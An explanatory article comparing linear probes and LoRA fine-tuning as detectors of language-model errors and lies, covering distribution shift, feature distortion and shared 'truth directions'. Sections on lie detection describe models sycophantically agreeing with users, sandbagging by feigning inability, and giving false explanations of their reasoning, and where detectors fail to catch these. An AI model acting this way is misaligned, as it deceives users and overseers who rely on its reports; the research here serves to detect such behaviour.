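How researchers fit the linear probe can also determine whether it beats a neural network. On the chat models in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, logistic regression with a weak penalty on large weights reached 0.935 at the best layer, compared with 0.950 for a neural network. With a penalty 1,000 times as strong, logistic regression reached 0.957. Researchers who tried only the weak penalty would have concluded that the signal was non-linear.

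### How many dimensions the signal needs

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how much of the hidden state a detector needs. In Gemma-2-2b, a hidden state has 2,304 numbers. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the hidden states varied most, kept only the top few, and retrained their neural network on those. They trained only on TriviaQA questions, then tested the network on TriviaQA, HaluEval, and PopQA, which asks about rarely mentioned people and things.

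| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not distinguishable from guessing |

With 64 directions, the detector kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. A developer who tested it on familiar trivia might drop the other 2,240 directions and then miss many errors about obscure subjects.

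The information that helps with rare subjects could still lie in just a few directions that rank below the top 128. The procedure ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, and a direction can be very informative even if they vary little along it. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the mean-shift direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variation. On TruthfulQA, five directions chosen for their variation gave an AUROC of 0.795, while five chosen for their relation to the labels gave 0.926. Keeping the directions most closely related to the TriviaQA labels might not preserve what helps with rare subjects either, because those labels show only what helps on TriviaQA.

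## How each method holds up on new tasks and formats

A detector trained on labels from one dataset can learn only what helps on that dataset, but it may later have to check medical advice, computer code or long reports. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Fine-tuning the model usually gives a higher AUROC than probing on familiar questions, but one theoretical argument implies that its AUROC should also fall more when the questions change.

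### Why fine-tuning might transfer worse

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a network simple enough for exact results. Its input x is a list of d numbers. A matrix B turns x into a smaller number of features, and a head v, which is a list of weights, turns the features into an output:

f(x) = vᵀBx

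Pretraining has produced a matrix B₀ that is close to the ideal one. A linear probe keeps B₀ and fits only v. Fine-tuning adjusts v and B together, with v starting at zero or random values. The training inputs vary in only some of the d directions, while later inputs also vary in the others.

Let each row of X be a training input and let Y hold the correct outputs. With squared error as the loss, the derivative with respect to B is

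∂L/∂B = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0. Multiplying the derivative by u therefore gives zero, so no training step changes Bu. Fine-tuning thus changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not the features in unseen directions. The same head has to work for both, but training fits it only to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

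For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so B₀ = (1, 1). In every training input, x₂ is zero. A linear probe learns v = 2, which is right for all inputs. Fine-tuning from v = 0 in very small steps ends at about v = 1.25 and B = (1.60, 1). This is also right on every training input, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, but for the new input (0, 1) it gives 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25.

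The remedy is to fit the head first, as a linear probe, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v would start at 2, so the training error would already be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. In practice the pretrained features are imperfect, so fine-tuning still adjusts them, but there is less error to correct.

Imperfect features also give fine-tuning its advantage, because it can change them to fit the training data. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning will do better than a linear probe on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data, if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

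Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. In one of their ten shifts, they trained the networks on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

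The probe beat ordinary fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built to closely resemble the original ones. With features from a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning did better even on unfamiliar images, by 71% to 66%.

The evidence is less clear for the mechanism than for the trade-off. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but the difference was small. In the simple network, the features of unfamiliar images would not have moved at all in unseen directions. Fitting the head first cut both distances to about 0.001.

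### Changing the format of the question

The argument applies only loosely to a LoRA detector. Twenty thousand answers contain enough tokens to cover all 4,096 directions of a hidden state, so some directions are rare in training but none are absent. LoRA also limits how the features can change, and Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that lightweight fine-tuning performs better under distribution shift than full fine-tuning does.

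Kapoor and colleagues trained detectors on multiple-choice exam questions and tested them on open-ended ones, then did the reverse. LoRA + Prompt, which trains adapters to answer a question about correctness, did almost as well on the new format as when it was trained on that format. Their frozen probe did not transfer well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. On open-ended questions, LoRA + Prompt trained only on multiple choice beat a probe trained on open-ended answers.

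This is the opposite of what the theory predicts for large shifts, for several possible reasons. The adapters had a rank of only 8, and a penalty kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. LoRA + Prompt also adds no new head and instead uses the model's existing output weights for the tokens standing for "yes" and "no". This resembles fitting the head first, but only a little, because the same models judged their open-ended answers poorly before training.

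The simplest explanation may be that the theory's main condition, good frozen features, didn't hold. The probe did poorly on open-ended questions even when it had trained on them. A linear probe at a better layer might also have transferred better. Kapoor and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time in the format test. They also left out their LoRA detector with a new head, the version closest to the one in the theory.

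The training data for LoRA + Prompt contained almost no social science questions, yet the method did about as well on them as on other subjects. It also gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than the untrained model did.

The task furthest from the training data was computer programming, which the data did not include. On 62 easy programming problems, training raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80 for LLaMA-2 7B, from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B and from 0.47 to 0.70 for Mistral's chat version. The LLaMA figure means little, because that model solved only two of the problems. Calibration improved less reliably than AUROC, with calibration error falling from 70% to 21% for Mistral 7B but rising by three to five percentage points for the other two models. The programming test did not include a probe for comparison.

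### From long answers to short ones

Kapoor and colleagues found that transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice questions was easier than the reverse. Obeso and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained some probes only on long factual answers and others only on short trivia answers, then tested all the probes on both types of answer.

When tested on trivia, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on trivia. When tested on long answers, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers. Training on more trivia improved their scores but did not close the gap at any training set size.

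One likely reason is that a long answer can contain invented people, dates, court cases and citations, while a trivia answer usually contains a single fact. The asymmetry is unfortunate for developers because short answers are much cheaper to label. Obeso and colleagues expect LoRA detectors to show it too, since they attribute it to the data rather than the probe's capacity, but they ran this experiment only with linear probes.

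### Lies of a new kind

Fine-tuned detectors did much worse in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on lies rather than errors. The researchers asked models a question neutrally to establish what they believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by having the model act as a company's spokesperson. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 judged whether it was a lie. The 12 settings included flattering a user by agreeing with a false opinion, pretending to be unable to do something ("sandbagging"), and giving a false explanation of how the model reached an answer.

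They then used LoRA to train Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. Training on half the types of lie raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. The AUROC on the other half was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Larger models often did better with a prompt alone, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts.

Like LoRA + Prompt, this detector puts the task into words and uses the model's own output, so those features don't guarantee good transfer. The shift may have been larger here, because pretending to be bad at chess and flattering a user may have little in common inside a model, whereas multiple-choice and open-ended questions share the same idea of correctness.

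The pattern of transfer supports this explanation. A detector trained on claimed inability at text-character tasks also worked well on claimed inability at chess, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that transfer followed surface similarity rather than deceptive intent. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on more types of lie together did not improve performance on new types.

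Some failures may come from incorrect labels. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels, and a model playing a role may have adopted its character's beliefs rather than lied. In other cases, the model may not have access to the fact it has to report. In one setting, models chose an option because it had a star next to it, then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, training can't draw on that information to make the model admit the lie.

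The experiment by Hopkins and colleagues is evidence that fine-tuned detectors can fail on new types of lie. They did not test probes, so the experiment doesn't show that probes would succeed. They say that methods based on internal representations might do better but have generalisation problems of their own.

### Probes outside their training data

There is also plenty of evidence that probes can fail. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied answers that are supposed to follow a document supplied with the question. An answer counts as a hallucination if it departs from the document. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, combines question answering, summaries, and descriptions of structured data.

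A logistic regression probe on LLaMA-2 7B had an AUROC of 0.80 on the whole of RAGTruth, but only 0.64 to 0.69 on its three tasks separately. The overall score is higher because the model hallucinated much more often when describing structured data (86% of responses) than when answering questions (52%) or summarizing (46%). A rule that flags every structured-data description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of the responses. A probe can easily learn this rule, since another linear probe identified the structured-data task perfectly from the hidden states.

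The rule does not help on a dataset with only one task. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied the RAGTruth probe to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its AUROC was 0.51. Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored 0.45 to 0.56. These scores had little room to fall, because the same probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks they were trained on.

The score of 0.51 may slightly understate the probe's performance. The probe's AUROC figures almost match its average recall over the two classes, as they would if they came from yes-or-no predictions rather than the underlying scores. In that case, a badly placed cut-off could hide some ability to rank answers. The figures for Azaria and Mitchell's neural network don't show this pattern, but the network still scored only 0.55 on SQuAD.

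Switching datasets usually changes several things at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates three of them. It uses 500 American medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual internet English. Linear probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much the average fell after each change.

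| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The fall for writing style depends on how the researchers choose the layer. The main figure uses the layer that did best on each style's test questions, and other ways of choosing it give falls of 0.08 to 0.16. Even a fall of 0.16 is smaller than the fall on MedMCQA, where the probes were only slightly better than guessing.

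Probes transfer poorly between MedQA and MedMCQA in both directions, so the two datasets must lead probes to learn different things. A probe trained on MedMCQA scored only 0.607 on MedQA, where a probe trained on MedQA does much better. These models' hidden states may contain little evidence of correctness on MedMCQA, but that alone would not explain the low score on MedQA.

The drops for specialty and style are too small to explain the difference, even when added together. When Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA but kept the answers the same, the AUROC hardly changed (0.559 against 0.561). The study suggests that the cause may be how the exam writers composed the wrong answers, but it did not test this.

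The style of a question affects the best cut-off between "correct" and "wrong" more than it affects how well the probe ranks answers. For one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across question styles. A hospital that set the cut-off on textbook questions could get a very different false-alarm rate on doctors' notes, even if the probe still ranked those answers fairly well.

Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.06 of AUROC on the three styles other than textbook prose, and lowered AUROC on textbook prose by at most 0.03. The difference-of-means direction, a simpler probe than logistic regression, fell by 0.075 on average when the style changed, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression, and it was 0.07 better on doctors' notes. The trade-off that Kumar and colleagues describe may therefore exist among probes too, since logistic regression fits the training data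 more closely.

The probes were also usable on some questions from real patients. On 84 questions from an online forum, the two larger models' probes scored 0.68 and 0.70, but the two smaller models' probes scored only 0.54 and 0.61. All the answers in the exam datasets were written by exam writers or rewritten by Claude, so these results concern the truth of supplied answers rather than the models' own mistakes. The main comparisons did not include a fine-tuned detector.

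### Earlier tests with both methods

Two earlier studies tested both kinds of classifier on the same shifts, although neither was about detecting errors. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better. They created 69 shifts, such as training on programming and testing on history. In some shifts, a feature that went with good responses in training went with bad ones in the test. For example, in one shift the better responses were shorter in training and longer in the test.

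Their measure takes account of tasks that the model finds hard in any case. It is

(S − Z) / T

where S is the accuracy on the new task after training on the old one. Z is the accuracy of an untrained rule that picks the response the model finds more probable. T is the best accuracy anyone got by training on the new task itself. If S is 70%, Z is 60% and T is 95%, the score is 11%.

The table compares LoRA on LLaMA-30B with a difference-of-means direction on the same model. The first row is ordinary accuracy, and the others use the measure above.

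| Test | Difference-of-means direction | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the training data | 86% | 94% |
| Large changes of subject, difficulty or format | 7% | 7% |
| Traps | 14% | 9% |
| The 15 hardest shifts | 12% | 4% |

These results look like the predicted trade-off. LoRA was clearly better on familiar data, while the simpler method was better when a misleading feature's correlation with the label reversed. The two methods tied on shifts that were large but involved no such reversal. When labels from the new task were available, LoRA was the best of the seven methods on 81% of the datasets.

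The last row exaggerates the difference, since Clymer and colleagues chose its 15 shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. The difference is smaller in the rows above it, which are fairer comparisons. The difference-of-means direction was also unreliable, performing close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts. Promising $100 for disobeying an instruction often made the LoRA classifier prefer the disobedient response.

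A shift in difficulty seems easier for both methods to handle than some other shifts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. For example, they trained on science questions for 8- to 11-year-olds and tested on those for 13-year-olds, or trained on high school questions and tested on college ones. The models had to answer the questions rather than judge finished answers. The linear probe scored each option from the frozen model's hidden state and chose the highest-scoring one, which is close to detecting a correct answer.

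They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

(Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

If an untrained model answers 50% of hard questions correctly, training on hard questions raises this to 60% and training on easy ones raises it to 58%, then easy data provides 80% of the gain from hard data. Hase and colleagues report that this share was usually between 70% and 100% for linear probes, prompts with solved examples and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory. Easy data could even be the better choice when hard questions were expensive to label or their labels contained more mistakes. The benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is very large.

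If error detectors behave the same way, a developer could train a detector on easy questions that anyone can check, then use it on harder ones. But a strong model makes few mistakes on easy questions, so there may be too few wrong answers to learn from.

### Which shifts favour which method

The table lists the language-model experiments that tried both methods on the same shift. The first three are about model errors.

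| Change between training and test | Better method | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice to open-ended exam questions | LoRA + Prompt, over a small neural network probe | Kapoor and colleagues |
| General factual answers to medical conversations | LoRA, by 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC over a linear probe | Obeso and colleagues |
| General factual answers to mathematics | LoRA, by 0.01 to 0.04 AUROC over a linear probe | Obeso and colleagues |
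| Large changes of subject, difficulty or format when judging instructions | Tie | Clymer and colleagues |
| A misleading feature changes sides | Difference-of-means direction, over LoRA | Clymer and colleagues |
| Easy to hard questions | Both kept most of the benefit | Hase and colleagues |

For model errors, the theory's prediction failed in each of these comparisons. Fine-tuned classifiers still beat probes when the subject or format changed but the task was still to judge whether an answer was correct. Probes may do better when the training data contain a strong shortcut that later becomes misleading, as in the traps. This is much less certain, because the evidence comes from one study of instruction-following with a model from 2023.

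Other shifts have results for only one of the methods: probes for changes in writing style, medical specialty, medical exam and the length of training answers, and fine-tuned detectors for programming problems and new types of lie. A fine-tuned detector might lose as much performance between MedQA and MedMCQA as the probes did, or it might lose more because it can learn the exam writers' habits more thoroughly.

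Fitting the head before fine-tuning would be easy to try on error detectors. In the setup of Obeso and colleagues, the linear probe and the LoRA detector use the same kind of head, so LoRA training could start from the trained probe. If feature distortion is a problem for error detectors, this should help most on data unlike the training set.

The choice of training data may matter more than the choice of method. On long answers, LoRA beat a linear probe by about 0.04 AUROC. Training a probe on trivia instead of long answers lowered AUROC by about 0.10, and moving a probe from one medical exam to another lowered it by 0.21. A developer who can make only one improvement would probably gain more from labelling answers like those the detector will be used on than from switching from a probe to LoRA.

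## Whether models have one direction for truth or many

Developers often can't label answers like the ones a detector will check, because they don't know what people will ask. A linear probe can still work on unfamiliar questions if the model represents truth along a similar direction across tasks. If the same flat boundary separates true from false statements about cities and correct from incorrect solutions to equations, a probe trained on cities could also check equations. Researchers disagree about whether models have a shared direction, partly because they measure it in different ways.

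### Evidence for a shared direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark tested LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each main dataset used one topic and one sentence template, so the number comparisons and the Spanish translations had little in common except that both included true and false statements. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements still classified over 95% of the translation statements correctly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

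A probe trained to recognise probable text did much worse. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, though "France" would make the statement false. On datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, as in this example, this probe did worse than guessing.

The shared direction was clearer in the largest model. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent simpler features, such as how closely two words are associated, which can correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. Training a probe on statements together with their opposites makes such a feature useless for separating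 true from false, and it improved transfer.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how a truth direction could arise. It analyses a one-layer model that reads two facts in a row, either both true or both random. If the first fact is false, the model should be less confident about the second, so keeping track of truth improves its predictions. The model develops a linear truth direction and uses it to adjust its confidence. A truth direction can emerge even if every training sequence is true, so this benefit can't be the only cause.

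Marks and Tegmark exclude question answering from their definition of truth, so their results don't show that one direction separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Negation and a second direction

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail when a statement contains "not". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose relation to truth depends on whether the statement is negated.

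Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +1 if the statement would be true without its "not", and −1 otherwise.

| Statement | Hidden state | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
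| Paris is not the capital of Germany | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The two numbers always match in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can use either number equally well. If it weights them equally, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. A probe trained on both kinds of statement learns to give the second number no weight.

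Bürger and colleagues used this idea to build a lie detector from simple labelled statements. An online summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The conference abstract gives 82% for such lies, and their talk slides give 93.8% on 52 scenarios, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In reply to a reader of the summary, Bürger acknowledged that the general direction might be a combination of other features, which could stop occurring together in new kinds of text.

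The number of directions may also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but up to layer 10 they nearly always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers they separated true from false well for both kinds of statement.

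Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 0.38 of this variation and the general one for about 0.1. The two directions were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated after that. The two-dimensional space may therefore be a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, probes could detect truth only in later layers and converged less on a stable direction.

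### Transfer within a skill

Most of this evidence comes from statements supplied to models, but Orgad and colleagues used models' own answers. They trained linear probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on all ten. In their table of results, the diagonal shows how well each probe does on its own task, and the other cells show how well it transfers to other tasks.

For Mistral 7B, most of the apparent transfer between tasks disappeared when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC of a simple score based on the model's output at the exact answer. Before the subtraction, most cells were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a shared direction because they had replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, to give credit for signals that reverse between tasks. An AUROC of 0.35 thus became 0.65, and even random scores could not end up below 0.5.

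The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks that use similar skills, such as from one fact-recall dataset to another or from one common-sense dataset to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways to encode truthfulness. Their subtraction is a good test of whether a probe is worth using on a new task, but a weaker test of whether a shared direction exists, because the model's output could reflect that direction too.

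Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found similar groups in seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not between those sets and biology or mathematics. Training on six tasks together did not fix the poor transfer to the seventh. A more flexible detector, which sent each hidden state to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better on the unseen task than a linear probe trained on the same six.

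A probe's low score on a new task can also mean that the hidden states contain less evidence there. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows this with small models trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the share of variation that a probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the most that anyone could predict from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Azizian and colleagues check for this by comparing each transferred probe with one trained on the new task. The transferred probes usually did much worse, so missing evidence can't explain the failures.

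### What the angle between two probes means

Azizian and colleagues attribute these failures to the directions of the probes. To compare two weight vectors a and b, they use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.

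Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random vectors the size of these hidden states (3,584 numbers) would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports near-orthogonal directions for different tasks and gives this as the reason probes don't transfer.

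A low cosine doesn't prove that two probes respond to different things, however, because it counts every number in the hidden state equally, even those that hardly vary. Take two probes with weights

a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3)

The two probes have a cosine of 1/10, an angle of 84 degrees. Suppose the first number in the hidden states has a standard deviation of 1, the other two have standard deviations of 0.1, and all three vary independently. The state (1, 0.1, −0.1) scores 1.3 on the first probe and 0.7 on the second, and the state (−1, 0.1, −0.1) scores −0.7 and −1.3. The probes give each state scores of the same sign because the first number determines most of both scores. Across all states, the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.92.

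Trained probes can easily differ in this way. If a number barely varies, changing its weight barely affects the training loss, so its weight may depend largely on chance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that hidden states with 8,192 numbers varied mainly along fewer than 200 directions. They therefore use a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

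cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, which is 0.92 in the example.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how strongly each measure correlates with transfer between datasets. For every pair of datasets, they compared a probe trained on the first with a probe trained on the second, and measured the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. The table shows the share of variation in AUROC (R²) explained by a linear fit to each measure.

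| Model and type of dataset | Weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |

They also prove why the relationship is nearly straight. Let s be the distance between a probe's average scores for the two classes on the new data, in standard deviations. If the classes are the same size and their scores follow bell curves, then

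AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The second formula assumes that the reference probe separates the classes very well. When s is 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45, and when s is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Except near the extremes, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the weighted cosine. The relationship is weaker for difference-of-means directions (an R² of 0.79).

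A developer can't use this to predict transfer without labels, because the reference probe has to learn from labelled examples of the new task. The close fit is also less surprising than it looks, since any probe whose scores closely track those of an excellent probe must do well itself. The work does show that ordinary cosines are poor evidence for separate representations. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, these cosines accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much performance probes lost when transferred.

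Azizian and colleagues also compared sparse probes, which are trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights, while tasks with good transfer shared over 30%. This evidence has a similar weakness, because if several numbers in a hidden state carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep just one of them, and two probes can arbitrarily keep different ones.

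The cross-task AUROC figures don't depend on any of these measures, so the failures to transfer are real. But a direction that works on both tasks might still exist, even though a probe trained on one of them did not find it.

### From broad to narrow directions

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Linear probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. The probes also worked on some earlier tests in which models lied about insider trading, hid their abilities or played a role.

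They failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One covers sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a made-up expert's biography and preferred answer. The researchers counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie.

Some of these switches may have been sincere, since it can be reasonable to defer to an expert. The model switched more often when it was less confident, which fits this explanation. However, the results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On those questions, the new answers were wrong as well as sycophantic, so a probe trained on ordinary facts would miss many errors that a model makes by agreeing with its user.

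The other dataset reverses what the user expects. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a false statement follows the instruction and a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth, which is below chance, as expected when the labels for true and false statements are swapped. A probe trained on the ordinary types would score close to 0 on the inverted dataset if it detected literal truth whatever the prompt. It scored about 0.55, which suggests that the instruction disrupted the usual signal and didn't just swap the labels.

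Yet a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, and that training on only one type of truth fails to find it.

That conclusion is uncertain, because a joint probe can succeed without any shared direction. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and truth changes only the first in one task and only the second in another, while the other number stays at zero. The separate probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are useless on each other's tasks, but their sum, (1, 1), works on both. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They take this as evidence that the probes are orthogonal, but the sum would also work if the probes were identical. Only a test on tasks left out of training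 can distinguish a shared direction from a collection of narrow ones.

The transfer among the five types of truth is better evidence of sharing, since each probe had trained on only one type. Ying and colleagues also looked for narrower directions by removing the broad ones. If v is a probe's direction, replacing each hidden state h with

h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v

removes everything that lies along v. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction, trained another, and repeated this. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading. After removing several broad directions, and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, they could still find directions that worked well on one dataset but were close to guessing on the rest.

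In another experiment, researchers erased the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. The new probes still worked on the types they were trained on and some others, but no longer transferred to certain types. Different groups of tasks therefore seem to share different directions.

### How shared and separate directions can coexist

A simple model makes the findings compatible. Suppose that in every task, a true answer shifts the hidden state by a shared vector g plus a vector s that is specific to the task. All these vectors are orthogonal, and each s is twice as long as g. The difference-of-means probes for two tasks then have a cosine of

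‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + ‖s‖²) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

The direction g works on both tasks, although someone who looked only at this cosine might conclude that the tasks have little in common. The specific parts also add noise when a probe is applied to a new task.

Averaging the probes from K tasks keeps g at full strength while the task-specific parts partly cancel. The cosine between the average and g is 1/√(1 + 4/K), which is 0.45 for one task, 0.77 for six and 0.95 for 40. According to Ying and colleagues, the probes in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lost about 25% accuracy on new data after training on one dataset, but transferred well after training on more than 40. The effect of averaging may help explain why those probes transferred well, while training on six tasks was not enough for Azizian and colleagues. The two studies also differ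 in other ways, so the number of tasks may not fully explain the difference.

A direction that detects truth doesn't necessarily control the model's output. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured whether the model then favoured the right answers to factual questions more strongly. Most task-specific directions slightly strengthened this preference, while the general one slightly weakened it. This matters little for a detector, which only has to read the signal.

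### What post-training changed

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on four of the ordinary types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models.

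Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when they fitted the probes with a much stronger penalty on large weights. Any further training of a model may move the direction a probe relies on, so developers have reason to test the probe again afterwards.

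### What this means for choosing a detector

If a shared direction exists, varied training data should help a linear probe more than extra examples of one task. Careful labelling may sometimes have the same effect. Bhandari and colleagues balanced their labels so that features of the answer alone could not predict them, hoping that a probe trained on one dataset would transfer to others.

A detector that can change its features has an advantage when no single direction in the frozen states works for every task. For example, a number in the hidden state might be high for correct answers in one task and for wrong answers in another. Adapters could learn to tell the tasks apart and reverse the number in one of them before it reaches the classifier. Kapoor and colleagues' frozen probe had no such correction, which may be one reason it did poorly on open-ended questions.

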